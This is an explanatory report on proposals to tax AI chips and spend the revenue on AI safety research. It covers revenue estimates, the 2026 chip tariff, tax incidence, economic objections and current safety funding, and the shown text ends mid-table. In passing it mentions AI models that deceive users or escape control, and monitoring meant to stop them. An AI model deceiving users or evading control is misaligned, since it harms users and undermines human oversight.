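# Using chip-tax revenue to fund AI safety research: how much money could usefully be spent and on what

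## The proposal: tax AI chips and spend the money on safety

A chip tax is a levy on the sale, import or ownership of AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. Some supporters would spend part of the revenue on safety research, meaning work to make AI systems behave as intended, to detect when they do not, or to limit the harm they can do. The proposal combines two standard ideas from public finance, taxing an activity that endangers other people and paying for research that no company has enough reason to fund alone. American politicians proposed several AI taxes in 2026, nearly all of them to help workers or households. Spending the money on safety remains a minority idea, with more support on internet forums and in a few academic papers than in Congress.

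### Chips, compute and tokens

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers, and an AI chip can do thousands of the individual multiplications at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs.

AI chips have several features that would make them easier to tax. Only a handful of companies design them, and American AI relies almost exclusively on factories in Taiwan to make them, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities*. They are also expensive. In endorsing a bill that would require AI chips to verify their location, the Action Fund cited an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. Physical goods this expensive are easier to count than hours of software use. But the smuggled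 chips got past export controls, and a tax would give buyers another reason to hide what they own.

Defining the taxed hardware in law is harder than counting it. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a data-centre bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia in the U.S. Congress, defines it as a circuit that speeds up image rendering, graphics and parallel computation. That definition covers gaming cards and arguably leaves out Google's TPU, which has nothing to do with graphics. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont that is also before Congress, covers any semiconductor that will end up in an AI data centre or help to train or deploy models at scale, so whether a memory chip counts depends on who buys it. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026), an economist who opposes all such taxes, expects every definition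 to be either so narrow that firms avoid it by relabelling their products or so broad that it taxes everything with a processor.

Newspapers often use "compute tax" for several different levies. If a cloud company buys a chip for $40,000, a 10% chip tax means the company pays $4,000 once, at the purchase, even if the chip then sits idle. A compute tax is a levy on the use of computing power, however the company obtained the chip, so it applies to every hour of training, research and customer service. A token tax is a levy on the units of text or data that a model processes for its users. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes it as a surcharge at the point of sale, so a 10% tax raises ten cents on each dollar of billed tokens.

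The choice of what to tax affects safety as well as revenue. A tax on chips or compute raises the cost of training the most capable AI systems, but it also raises the cost of running safety experiments on the same machines. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, so training and research would be untaxed. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house would owe nothing on it.

### What the money would buy

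Safety research has several branches with quite different needs. Alignment training is the attempt to shape a model's behaviour while it learns, for instance by rewarding honest answers, so that it pursues what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out which activity inside a model produces which behaviour. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with building weapons, or for bad tendencies, such as deceiving its users. Monitoring means having people or other programs watch what a model does while it is in use, and sometimes read its written reasoning, so that they can stop it before it does harm.

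Security researchers protect models from theft and manipulation, and try to keep them confined to the machines they are supposed to run on. Formal verification researchers write computer-checkable mathematical proofs that software has some property, such as never crashing on a given kind of input. Governance researchers study the laws, standards and institutions that could control AI, and related questions such as whether a chip tax is a good idea.

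Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper, through larger training runs, better data or more efficient methods. The line between capability and safety research is blurry, because a technique that gets a model to follow instructions also makes it a better product. Lists of safety topics can also be broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a tax credit for safety research, names eight qualifying areas, including data privacy. A fund that used this list could spend a lot without supporting any research on whether people can control a very capable model.

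### Why join a tax to research spending

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a developer trains a more powerful model, the developer's owners collect the profits, while everyone else bears part of the risk that the model helps a terrorist or escapes control. As Eyal and Arbel (2025) write in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, "the rewards from powerful models are private, the harms are socialized." A company in that position will take more risks and spend less on preventing harm than it would if it had to pay for the damage.

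Critics' favourite example of a failed voluntary promise is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a new safety research team. Less than a year later the team no longer existed and both its leaders had resigned, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) recounts. The group blames commercial pressure, which is plausible, but the sequence of events alone does not rule out other causes, such as a falling-out among the people involved. Whatever the cause, the episode shows that a voluntary promise does little to bind a company.

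Safety findings create an externality of the opposite kind. If one laboratory works out how to catch a model lying and publishes the method, its rivals can use it the next day without having paid for it. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to wait for somebody else's results, or to keep its own secret. (This is why the tax credit just mentioned, as described in Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), would go only to companies that publish what they find.)

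The arguments for taxing chips and for funding safety research don't depend on each other. A tax would discourage chip purchases by raising their price, however the government used the revenue, and a government could pay for more safety research out of income tax. An earmarked levy, a tax or fee whose revenue the law reserves for a stated purpose, would combine the two. *Taxing AI to serve public good* (O'Neil, 2025) gives as models the American petrol tax that pays for highways and the British television fee that pays for the BBC. People may accept a tax more readily when they can see where the money goes, and the revenue would grow along with the industry that makes the research necessary.

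Chip-tax revenue could grow faster than the safety field's ability to spend it well. Petrol-tax revenue and the need for road repairs rise roughly in step, because more driving wears out more road. Chip sales, however, could double in a year, and it takes longer than that to train a good interpretability researcher. Economists speak of absorptive capacity, which here means the amount a field can spend in a year before an extra dollar buys little. They also distinguish the marginal return, which is what the next dollar buys, from what the average dollar has bought, so a field with an excellent record may still be unable to use another billion well. The first $100 million might hire capable people whom funders now turn away for lack of money, while a dollar added after the first $10 billion might only help fund a conference.

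Taxing AI also involves a trade-off between slowing it down and raising money, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* explains. A tax that sharply cuts the use of AI shrinks its own base and so raises less, which means that a tax that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. Anyone who wants a chip tax to both slow dangerous development and fund a large research programme has to decide how much of each they want.

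### From forum posts to newspapers

People who worried about AI catastrophe were proposing this kind of tax by the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The authors of one forum post, written for a hackathon on slowing AI down, wanted to tax the training of large models in proportion to their size and their data. The fee for a model was

fee = max(P × D × γ − cap, 0)

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D the bytes of training data, γ a rate for that type of data and *cap* an exemption for small projects. Anyone who trained an existing model further would pay the difference between its new fee and its old one. With no exemption, and a rate that charged $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, a small model for spotting skin cancer would owe 73 cents. The authors suggested several uses for the money,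 including a basic income, aid to poorer countries and safety research.

A reader raised an objection that also applies to a chip tax. A flat tax works for carbon because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the damage of one. In AI, the first company to train a more powerful model adds most of the danger, and companies that later build something similar add much less, but a flat tax charges them all at the same rate. The reader suggested basing the tax on how close a new model comes to the state of the art, and thought a permit system would be better still. This seems right to me about frontier risk, though a chip tax could still raise money for research even if it is a poorly targeted deterrent.

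Another post from those weeks proposed taxing the profits that companies make from AI, and gave safety research a more central place. Such a tax might lead AI companies to cut safety researchers' jobs, so the government would use the revenue to fund non-profit safety work instead. With around 400 safety researchers paid an average of $400,000, the whole field would cost only $160 million a year, or about 0.04% of American corporate tax revenue.

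When the idea reached economists and newspapers three years later, its purpose had shifted to dealing with the loss of jobs. The Wall Street Journal ran an article on the compute tax in early May 2026. The economist Anton Korinek told the paper that the idea "really has become much more mainstream in the last three months", according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson called the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a remark Albrecht quotes in order to attack it. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, wanted the revenue to go straight to ordinary people. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026), which defends taxing GPUs in particular, also proposes using the money for a safety net if AI takes people's jobs and ordinary taxes can raise no more.

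### Where current proposals would send the money

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 6 August. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater, and that both rates would rise with unemployment. All the receipts would go into a trust fund, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The fund would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) also lists scientific research, so a university could conceivably use the money to hire a safety researcher. But Casar's office presents the bill as a jobs programme in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect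 Workers* (2026).

Sanders would tax each large AI company in shares, requiring it to issue enough new stock for the government to hold half of its stock. A public fund would pay out 5% of its value a year for direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. The bill addresses safety through the votes attached to the shares, since the commissioners who cast them would have to promote public safety, worker welfare and three other goals. A columnist excerpted on TaxProf Blog doubts that owning shares would stop an AI from inventing a superbug, and puts more faith in regulation and supervision.

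Warner's bill works most like an earmarked chip tax. Companies can now deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, and the bill would end this for equipment in AI data centres, including chips. Each year for five years, the Treasury would calculate the extra revenue from this change and move that amount into a dedicated fund. The fund would pay for retraining workers, helping employers keep or redeploy them, and improving labour statistics. Congress would still have to vote to release the money, so reserving it would not guarantee that it was spent.

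Other plans follow the same pattern. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked the public how to use a proposed tax on data-centre receipts, but wants to give priority to people whom AI harms economically. Representative Andrea Salinas, also of Oregon, would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour and spend the expected $1.76 billion a year on things like public lands, housing and hazardous-waste sites, Leddy reports. President Trump hinted in July at a public "contribution" from AI companies but gave few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models and also spoke of redistributing the money.

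Among politicians' plans, the one from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, comes closest to funding AI safety. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a payment to Americans that would begin if AI displaced enough workers, funded in part by a token tax. According to Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, some of the revenue would go to "public infrastructure to govern AI safely", after direct payments and worker training. That could mean government testing laboratories, inspectors or something else.

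*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to redistribute gains and costs, and to fund regulatory capacity, meaning the auditors, monitoring tools and technical experts that governments lack. Funding regulatory capacity overlaps with funding research on evaluation and monitoring, but it would not obviously pay for interpretability or alignment training. O’Neil does name AI safety research as a use for an AI tax, alongside grid upgrades, education technology, worker training, open-source models and mental health protections.

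No bill or official proposal among those examined reserves chip-tax revenue for safety research. One may exist in some legislature, but it has not entered the main debate. The politicians who want to tax AI have mostly promised the money for other purposes, so anyone who wants a share for safety research will have to show that it would do more good than jobs programmes or dividend cheques.

Whether the proposal would work depends on how much a chip tax would raise once buyers and sellers had adjusted to it, and on how much of that money safety researchers could use well, and for which kinds of work. If part of the aim is to change how AI companies use their computing power, it also depends on whether a tax, with or without a subsidy, would shift that power towards safety or only move it abroad.

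## What a chip tax would raise and who would pay it

A chip tax raises the tax rate multiplied by the value of the chips sold, once buyers and sellers have adjusted to it:

revenue = t × S(t)

Here t is the tax rate, and S(t) is the value of taxed sales at that rate, excluding the tax. Lawmakers choose t but have to estimate S(t), which depends on which chips the law covers, in which country, and how far the tax reduces sales or prices.

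### Revenue at 1%, 5% and 25%

The best public sales figures come from Nvidia, the largest seller. It reported data-centre revenue of $62.3 billion for the quarter to January 2026 (Nvidia 2026), $89.0 billion for the quarter to July (August results) and $107.6 billion for the quarter to October (November results). For the missing quarter, to April, the company's reported growth rate implies total revenue of about $81.5 billion. Data centres usually account for about 92% of the total, which gives roughly $75 billion. Data-centre revenue for the four quarters was therefore about $334 billion.

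This is one company's sales to the whole world. It includes networking equipment, which a narrow chip tax would miss, and leaves out AMD's chips and Google's TPUs. As a rough stand-in for world AI-chip sales, it gives these yearly revenues:

| Tax rate | Sales and prices unchanged | Buyers pay it all and buy less | Sellers absorb it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
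| 5% | $16.7 billion | $15.7 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 25% | $83.5 billion | $59.5 billion | $66.8 billion |

The third column depends on how strongly buyers react to price. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes the tariffs, assumes that a 1% price rise cuts purchases of computing goods by 1.15%. A 25% tax would then cut sales by about 29%. On the same assumption, revenue would peak at about $73 billion, at a tax rate of 43%, but a straight-line estimate is not reliable at a rate that high. In the last column, buyers pay the same total as before, so the seller's pre-tax price falls and the government collects 25% of a smaller amount.

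No single government could tax all of this. A US import tax would miss chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Europe, but it would still have a large base. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. Over a full year that would be about $286 billion, and a 5% tax would raise about $14 billion if imports didn't fall. The annual import total is close to Nvidia's worldwide sales partly because it covers complete servers, with their memory and other parts, including servers that have nothing to do with AI.

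A law that taxed chips but not servers would have a far smaller base. ITIF counts $48.1 billion of semiconductor imports in 2025, and a 5% tax on that would be $2.4 billion. Revenue would also depend on whether the tax was a percentage of value or a flat fee per machine. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the technology lobby group CCIA, found that the number of processing units arriving from Mexico fell by 24% in the year to August 2026 while their value more than doubled. A percentage tax on those units would have collected more than twice as much as the year before, while a flat fee would have collected less.

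A 1% tax on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about twenty times the cost of the whole safety field, which the 2023 forum post put at $160 million a year. Albrecht and Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, call the revenue from such taxes small because they are thinking of basic incomes and other programmes for the whole population, and for those they are right. Albrecht cites Korinek's remark to the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel points out that even a 100% tax on next year's AI spending, which an optimistic forecast puts at $1.4 trillion, would not close the federal deficit.

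### The tariff of January 2026

The United States already has a kind of chip tax. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), a proclamation President Trump signed on 14 January 2026, put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips from the following day. He imposed it under Section 232 of a 1962 trade act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

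The duty covers very few products. CBP's guidance for importers, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, sets two bands of processing performance and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory). The lower band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 on the government's performance scale, with a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The upper band runs from 20,800 to 21,100, with a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second. The duty does not apply to chips too powerful for both bands. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), these limits roughly match two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

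Most American uses of the covered chips are exempt as well. Importers owe no duty on chips for US data centres, which the customs agency defines as facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Chips for repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector are exempt too, so an American safety laboratory could import H200s for research duty-free. The tariff therefore falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States", in the words of White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

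Taxing imports that will be re-exported makes sense only as a way to collect a share of chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the proceeds. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers Trump first wanted 50%. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. But the Constitution bars export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel warned that handing over a share of the sales had no legal basis, and that the administration then devised the tariff.

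The result is an import duty that works like an export tax. A company that brings H200s from Taiwan into the United States for re-export to China has to account for the 25% duty on entry, as the National Law Review explains. Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. A government that wanted to fund safety research from sales abroad would face the same constitutional bar on export taxes, so it would have to route the chips through American customs or tax the seller's profits.

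The tariff has raised very little so far. In July a Commerce Department official called the number of H200s shipped to China "trivial" (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026), so the duty on them cannot have exceeded about $220 million. Nvidia assumed no such sales in its forecast for the following quarter.

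The potential tax base was much bigger. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for sale to Chinese companies, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), but the US and Chinese governments both control shipments, and few of the chips have shipped. At the $36,000 to $50,000 a chip implied by the smuggling estimate, a 25% duty on all of them would have raised $5 billion to $7 billion.

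A broader tariff may follow. The proclamation describes a second phase with "significant" duties on semiconductors, chip-making equipment and products that contain chips, which would include servers. It also required the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July. That report was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Lutnick has since said that a broad tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The aim is to bring factories back to the United States, and the proclamation reserves none of the money for research or any other purpose.

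South Korea's planned "future response fund" would use extra receipts from existing taxes rather than a new tax on chips. The extra receipts come from the rising profits of the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Stan (2026), in *South Korea plans future fund from chip tax windfall*, puts the two companies' combined operating profits at more than 600 trillion won this year (about $430 billion), up from 90 trillion the year before. The money would go to AI, advanced manufacturing, reducing inequality, and housing and jobs for people in their twenties and thirties. Because Korea taxes the companies' profits rather than each chip they sell, the fund doesn't raise chip prices. It would collect the most when chips are scarce and profits are high, and could collect almost nothing in a slump.

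### Who bears the tax

Tax incidence is how the burden of a tax divides between buyers and sellers, whoever hands over the money. It depends on which side can more easily walk away. Economists measure this with elasticities: the supply elasticity is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1%, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. For a small tax in a competitive market,

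buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

with the demand elasticity taken as a positive number. The fall in sales is roughly

fall in sales = t × (supply elasticity × demand elasticity) / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose a chip sells for $40,000 and the tax is $4,000. In the first case, every factory is full and cannot make another chip at any price. The supply elasticity is zero, so the buyers' share of the tax is zero. If Nvidia tried to charge $44,000, some buyers would drop out and leave it with unsold chips, so the buyer still pays $40,000 and Nvidia keeps $36,000. Nvidia bears the whole tax and sells as many chips as before.

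If both elasticities are 1, the buyers' share is 1/(1 + 1), or half. Buyers pay $42,000, Nvidia keeps $38,000, and sales fall by about 5%.

The market in 2026 looks much more like the first case. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on AI computing power. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, was running its key production lines at or above full capacity and putting off maintenance to do so. It reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more supply. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and TSMC had sold all the capacity of its fourth Arizona plant before construction began. Memory chips are also scarce, and the head of SK Hynix has said that the shortage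 could last until 2030. Rental prices also suggest a shortage. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although old hardware normally gets cheaper.

Supply is not completely fixed. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by a fifth between the July and October quarters, and AI companies have for years got more chips by outbidding smartphone makers for factory capacity. CNAS thinks this source of extra chips is running out. Most of the output arriving now comes from investments that companies made years ago, which a new tax could not undo.

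Nvidia could also afford to absorb a tax. Its gross margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, so a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to produce. After a $4,000 tax, Nvidia would still make about $26,000 per chip, before research and other overheads.

Two complications could move the burden back to buyers. First, the formula assumes that the price has risen until buyers want only as many chips as there are. If Nvidia is instead charging less than that and rationing its chips, it could add the tax to the price and still sell every one. Buyers would then pay the tax, though the number of chips would stay the same. Second, supply to any one country can be quite elastic even when world supply is fixed. If the tax applied only in the United States, Nvidia could sell the same chips in the Gulf or Europe at the full price, so American buyers would have to match that price and pay the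 tax on top.

This second point gives some support to industry forecasts that buyers would bear nearly all of the tax. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) assumes that buyers would bear close to 100% of a 25% tariff because American companies have no domestic alternative. That lack of an alternative shows that buyers could not avoid the tax by switching suppliers, but it does not show that Nvidia could avoid it by selling elsewhere. With world output fixed and most of the demand for AI chips in America, Nvidia could not redirect all its American sales to other countries without pushing down its prices there. Buyers and Nvidia would probably share the burden of a modest American tax, and Nvidia's share would be larger if other countries adopted the tax too.

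Because of the chip shortage, a 5% tax could raise around $15 billion a year for research while hardly reducing the number of chips in use. The tax itself would therefore do little to slow AI down. Spending the revenue might slow AI companies a little, if it went to renting chips that they would otherwise have used.

Over several years, buyers would bear more of the cost if the tax led TSMC and the memory companies to build fewer factories, because there would be fewer chips at the end of the decade. A lasting tax lowers what chip makers expect to earn, and TSMC's chief executive already admits to being "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI is real. CNAS expects the shortage to last at least through 2026, and TSMC has said that supply will not meet demand until 2027.

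### The case against taxing an input

Albrecht's main objection would apply even if the tax raised plenty of money. Under a theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, a government that can tax final consumption should not tax the inputs to production. Suppose a drug company can screen molecules with AI for $90 or in a laboratory for $100. If a tax raises the AI price to $105, the company will use the laboratory, which wastes $10 of real resources and brings the government nothing. A tax on the finished drug could raise the same money without changing how anyone makes it.

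Michel adds that the cost builds up along the supply chain. The chip tax raises the price of cloud computing, which raises the price of software, which raises costs for every firm that uses the software, so products with many stages of production carry the most hidden tax. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes the Brookings Institution economists Korinek and Lee Lockwood as saying that a direct tax on computing "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht and Michel also warn that taxes on capital, such as data centres, lower wages because workers with fewer tools produce less.

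How much this matters depends on the rate. Albrecht notes that the waste from a tax grows with the square of the rate. In the textbook model,

waste = ½ × t² × sales × (supply elasticity × demand elasticity) / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With $334 billion of sales and supply and demand elasticities of 1, a 5% tax would waste about $0.2 billion a year, and a 25% tax would waste about $5.2 billion, 25 times as much. If supply is fixed, sales don't fall and nothing is wasted. The estimates are too low if sales do fall, because Nvidia charges about four times its production cost and each lost sale also loses that margin. They also leave out inventions that cheaper computing would have made possible.

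The think tanks' forecasts of damage are far larger. ITIF calculates that a 25% tariff on all semiconductors would cost the economy $1.6 trillion over ten years. In an earlier study, ITIF (2025) estimated that such a tariff would collect $21 billion over a decade but lose the government $186 billion in other taxes as growth slowed. If that were right, a tariff would leave less money for research. But the $21 billion looks low beside ITIF's newer figures, which imply receipts of about $9 billion in the first year. ITIF also assumes that buyers pay the whole tariff and cut their purchases by 26%. With factories full and makers absorbing part of the tax, purchases and growth would both fall much less.

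CCIA's estimate has the same weakness. CCIA multiplies the share of data-centre spending that goes on computing equipment (78%) by the share of that equipment that is imported (80%) and by the tariff (25%), which gives a tax of 15.6% on building a data centre. It then assumes that the largest technology companies would delay or move abroad 10% of their planned spending, smaller, debt-financed developers 40%, and the rest 20%. The average is about 20%, or $450 billion over five years, a figure that CCIA doubled in October. CCIA calculated the 15.6% carefully, but the percentages for lost investment, which determine the whole result, are the lobby's own judgement.

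Supporters of a chip tax reply that the textbook advice against taxing inputs applies only when using them harms nobody else, or when some other policy deals with the harm. If training powerful models puts outsiders at risk, the price of chips is too low and a tax corrects it. Albrecht accepts this logic but points out that it could also justify a subsidy instead of a tax, if cheaper computing helps firms in every industry invent things and those firms do not pay the chip makers for all of that benefit.

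Nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle the question, and a flat tax on chips would in any case target the danger poorly. More expensive chips might also change how much developers spend on safety themselves. The externality argument justifies the research better than it justifies the tax. A low tax during a shortage needs less justification, because it would fall mostly on Nvidia's unusually high profits.

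Michel would leave those profits to the corporate income tax, which already applies to them. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, doubts that this tax collects much from the AI boom. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Amazon paid an effective rate of 1.4% and Microsoft 2.4%, compared with the statutory rate of 21%. This suggests that the current system leaves a good deal of profit untaxed, but repairing the corporate tax would distort production less than taxing chips.

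Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, defends the chip tax differently, arguing that Albrecht is describing the best tax for normal times. McCluskey fears that AI could take people's jobs so fast that tax revenue collapses just as welfare spending soars, causing a government debt crisis. In his plan, a temporary chip tax comes last, after a 30% value-added tax, a 2% land tax and a 35% corporate tax have still left a trillion-dollar gap. In such an emergency, some wasted output would be much less harmful than a debt crisis. But this argument does not justify a permanent chip tax for safety research. Ordinary taxes could easily raise a few billion dollars a year, so the case for raising it from chips has to rest on the shortage, the externality or the politics of earmarking.

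### Leaks in the base

The easiest way for a company to avoid a sales tax on chips is to design its own. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom and uses many of them in its own data centres, so there may be no sale at a market price to tax. A tax on imports or ownership would cover these chips, but probably at a low value. For example, a 5% tax would be $2,000 on a chip bought from Nvidia for $40,000, but only $500 on an equally good chip that a company has made for $10,000. The companies best placed to design their own chips are the giant cloud and internet firms, which are also Nvidia's biggest customers. They accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Taxing chips by their computing performance would remove the tax advantage, although officials would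 have to keep updating the measure.

In-house chips cannot quickly replace Nvidia's, because they are made in the same factories, which have little spare capacity. Google has reportedly failed to secure enough capacity for its own 2026 targets, and CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's production from four million chips to three million.

Data centres can also move. Albrecht expects that a tax imposed only by the United States would push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else power is cheap and taxes are low. McCluskey concedes that this would be a serious drawback in the long run, but replies that data centres take years to move and that some have to stay near their users to respond quickly. Both are probably right, on different timescales. The risk is to new projects, since a developer choosing a site for 2029 can compare tax rates before building. Customers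 can use data centres abroad without moving. Chinese companies already use data centres in third countries remotely, and BigGo Finance reports that Washington has been tightening its export rules on them since mid-November for this reason.

Smuggling is a smaller problem for a tax than for a ban. People smuggle chips into China because they cannot buy enough of them legally at any price. Evading a 5% tax on a $40,000 chip saves $2,000, but the smuggler has to pay for false papers and risk prosecution, and the buyer loses the manufacturer's support. A 25% tax would raise the saving to $10,000 and make evasion much more tempting. CNAS recommends using technology that verifies chips' locations to enforce export controls, and tax inspectors could use the same location records.

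Even if nobody avoided the tax, revenue would be hard to predict. A 5% tax on Nvidia's data-centre sales would have raised about $3.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026 and $5.4 billion in the quarter to October. Sales could fall just as fast. In the memory industry, repeated booms and busts have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones.

For now, sales are still rising. In November Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But a research programme lasts for years, and sales that far ahead are much harder to predict. If a fund spent each year's receipts as they came in, laboratories could hire hundreds of people one year and have to dismiss them two years later. The fund could avoid this by saving much of the money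 in good years and paying out a steadier sum.

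## What is spent on safety research now, and by whom

Donors and governments will together commit around $1.9 billion to AI safety this year, not counting what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The 2023 estimate of $160 million a year for the whole field is badly out of date. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, committed more than twice that amount in August 2026 alone. A 1% chip tax would raise $3.3 billion, which is about twenty times the 2023 estimate but less than twice what donors and governments will commit this year.

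### Donors, governments and companies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

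Some of these commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. If the average grant lasted two years, Coefficient Giving's grantees would spend about $675 million of its money in 2026, which is half of its 2025 commitments plus half of its 2026 commitments.

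The totals also depend on which grants count. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical AI safety alone at $157 million in 2025, which is up from $46 million in 2024 but less than half of the $351 million. A Coefficient Giving hiring notice gave a 2026 budget of around $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined.

For most other donors, the best source is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, which warns that many of its numbers are guesses. For example, it expects $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, because the total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, but Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reported just over $50 million for 2025. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one fund gives through another.

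The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and develops safeguards, has the largest published government budget. DSIT (2025), the government department that runs it, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers launched in 2025 with about £15 million, some of it from companies and charities. Spending by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office is harder to estimate. McAleese (2025) guessed in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that they had 10 and 50 people working on safety, respectively. At $400,000 a person, the average in the 2023 forum post, the two together would spend $24 million a year.

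Most AI companies publish no safety budget, so the best guide to their spending is how many safety researchers they employ. McAleese listed 90 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which is probably too low. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, or roughly 300 people. The Counterfactual, a blog about AI policy, puts the pay of most senior researchers at these companies at $500,000 to $1 million. At those rates, paying 90 to 300 people would cost $45 million to $300 million a year. Their computing power could easily cost as much again.

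| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What counts as safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $50m | $350m | Research and policy on catastrophic risks, mainly from AI | Longview Philanthropy; *AI safety funder bulletin* |
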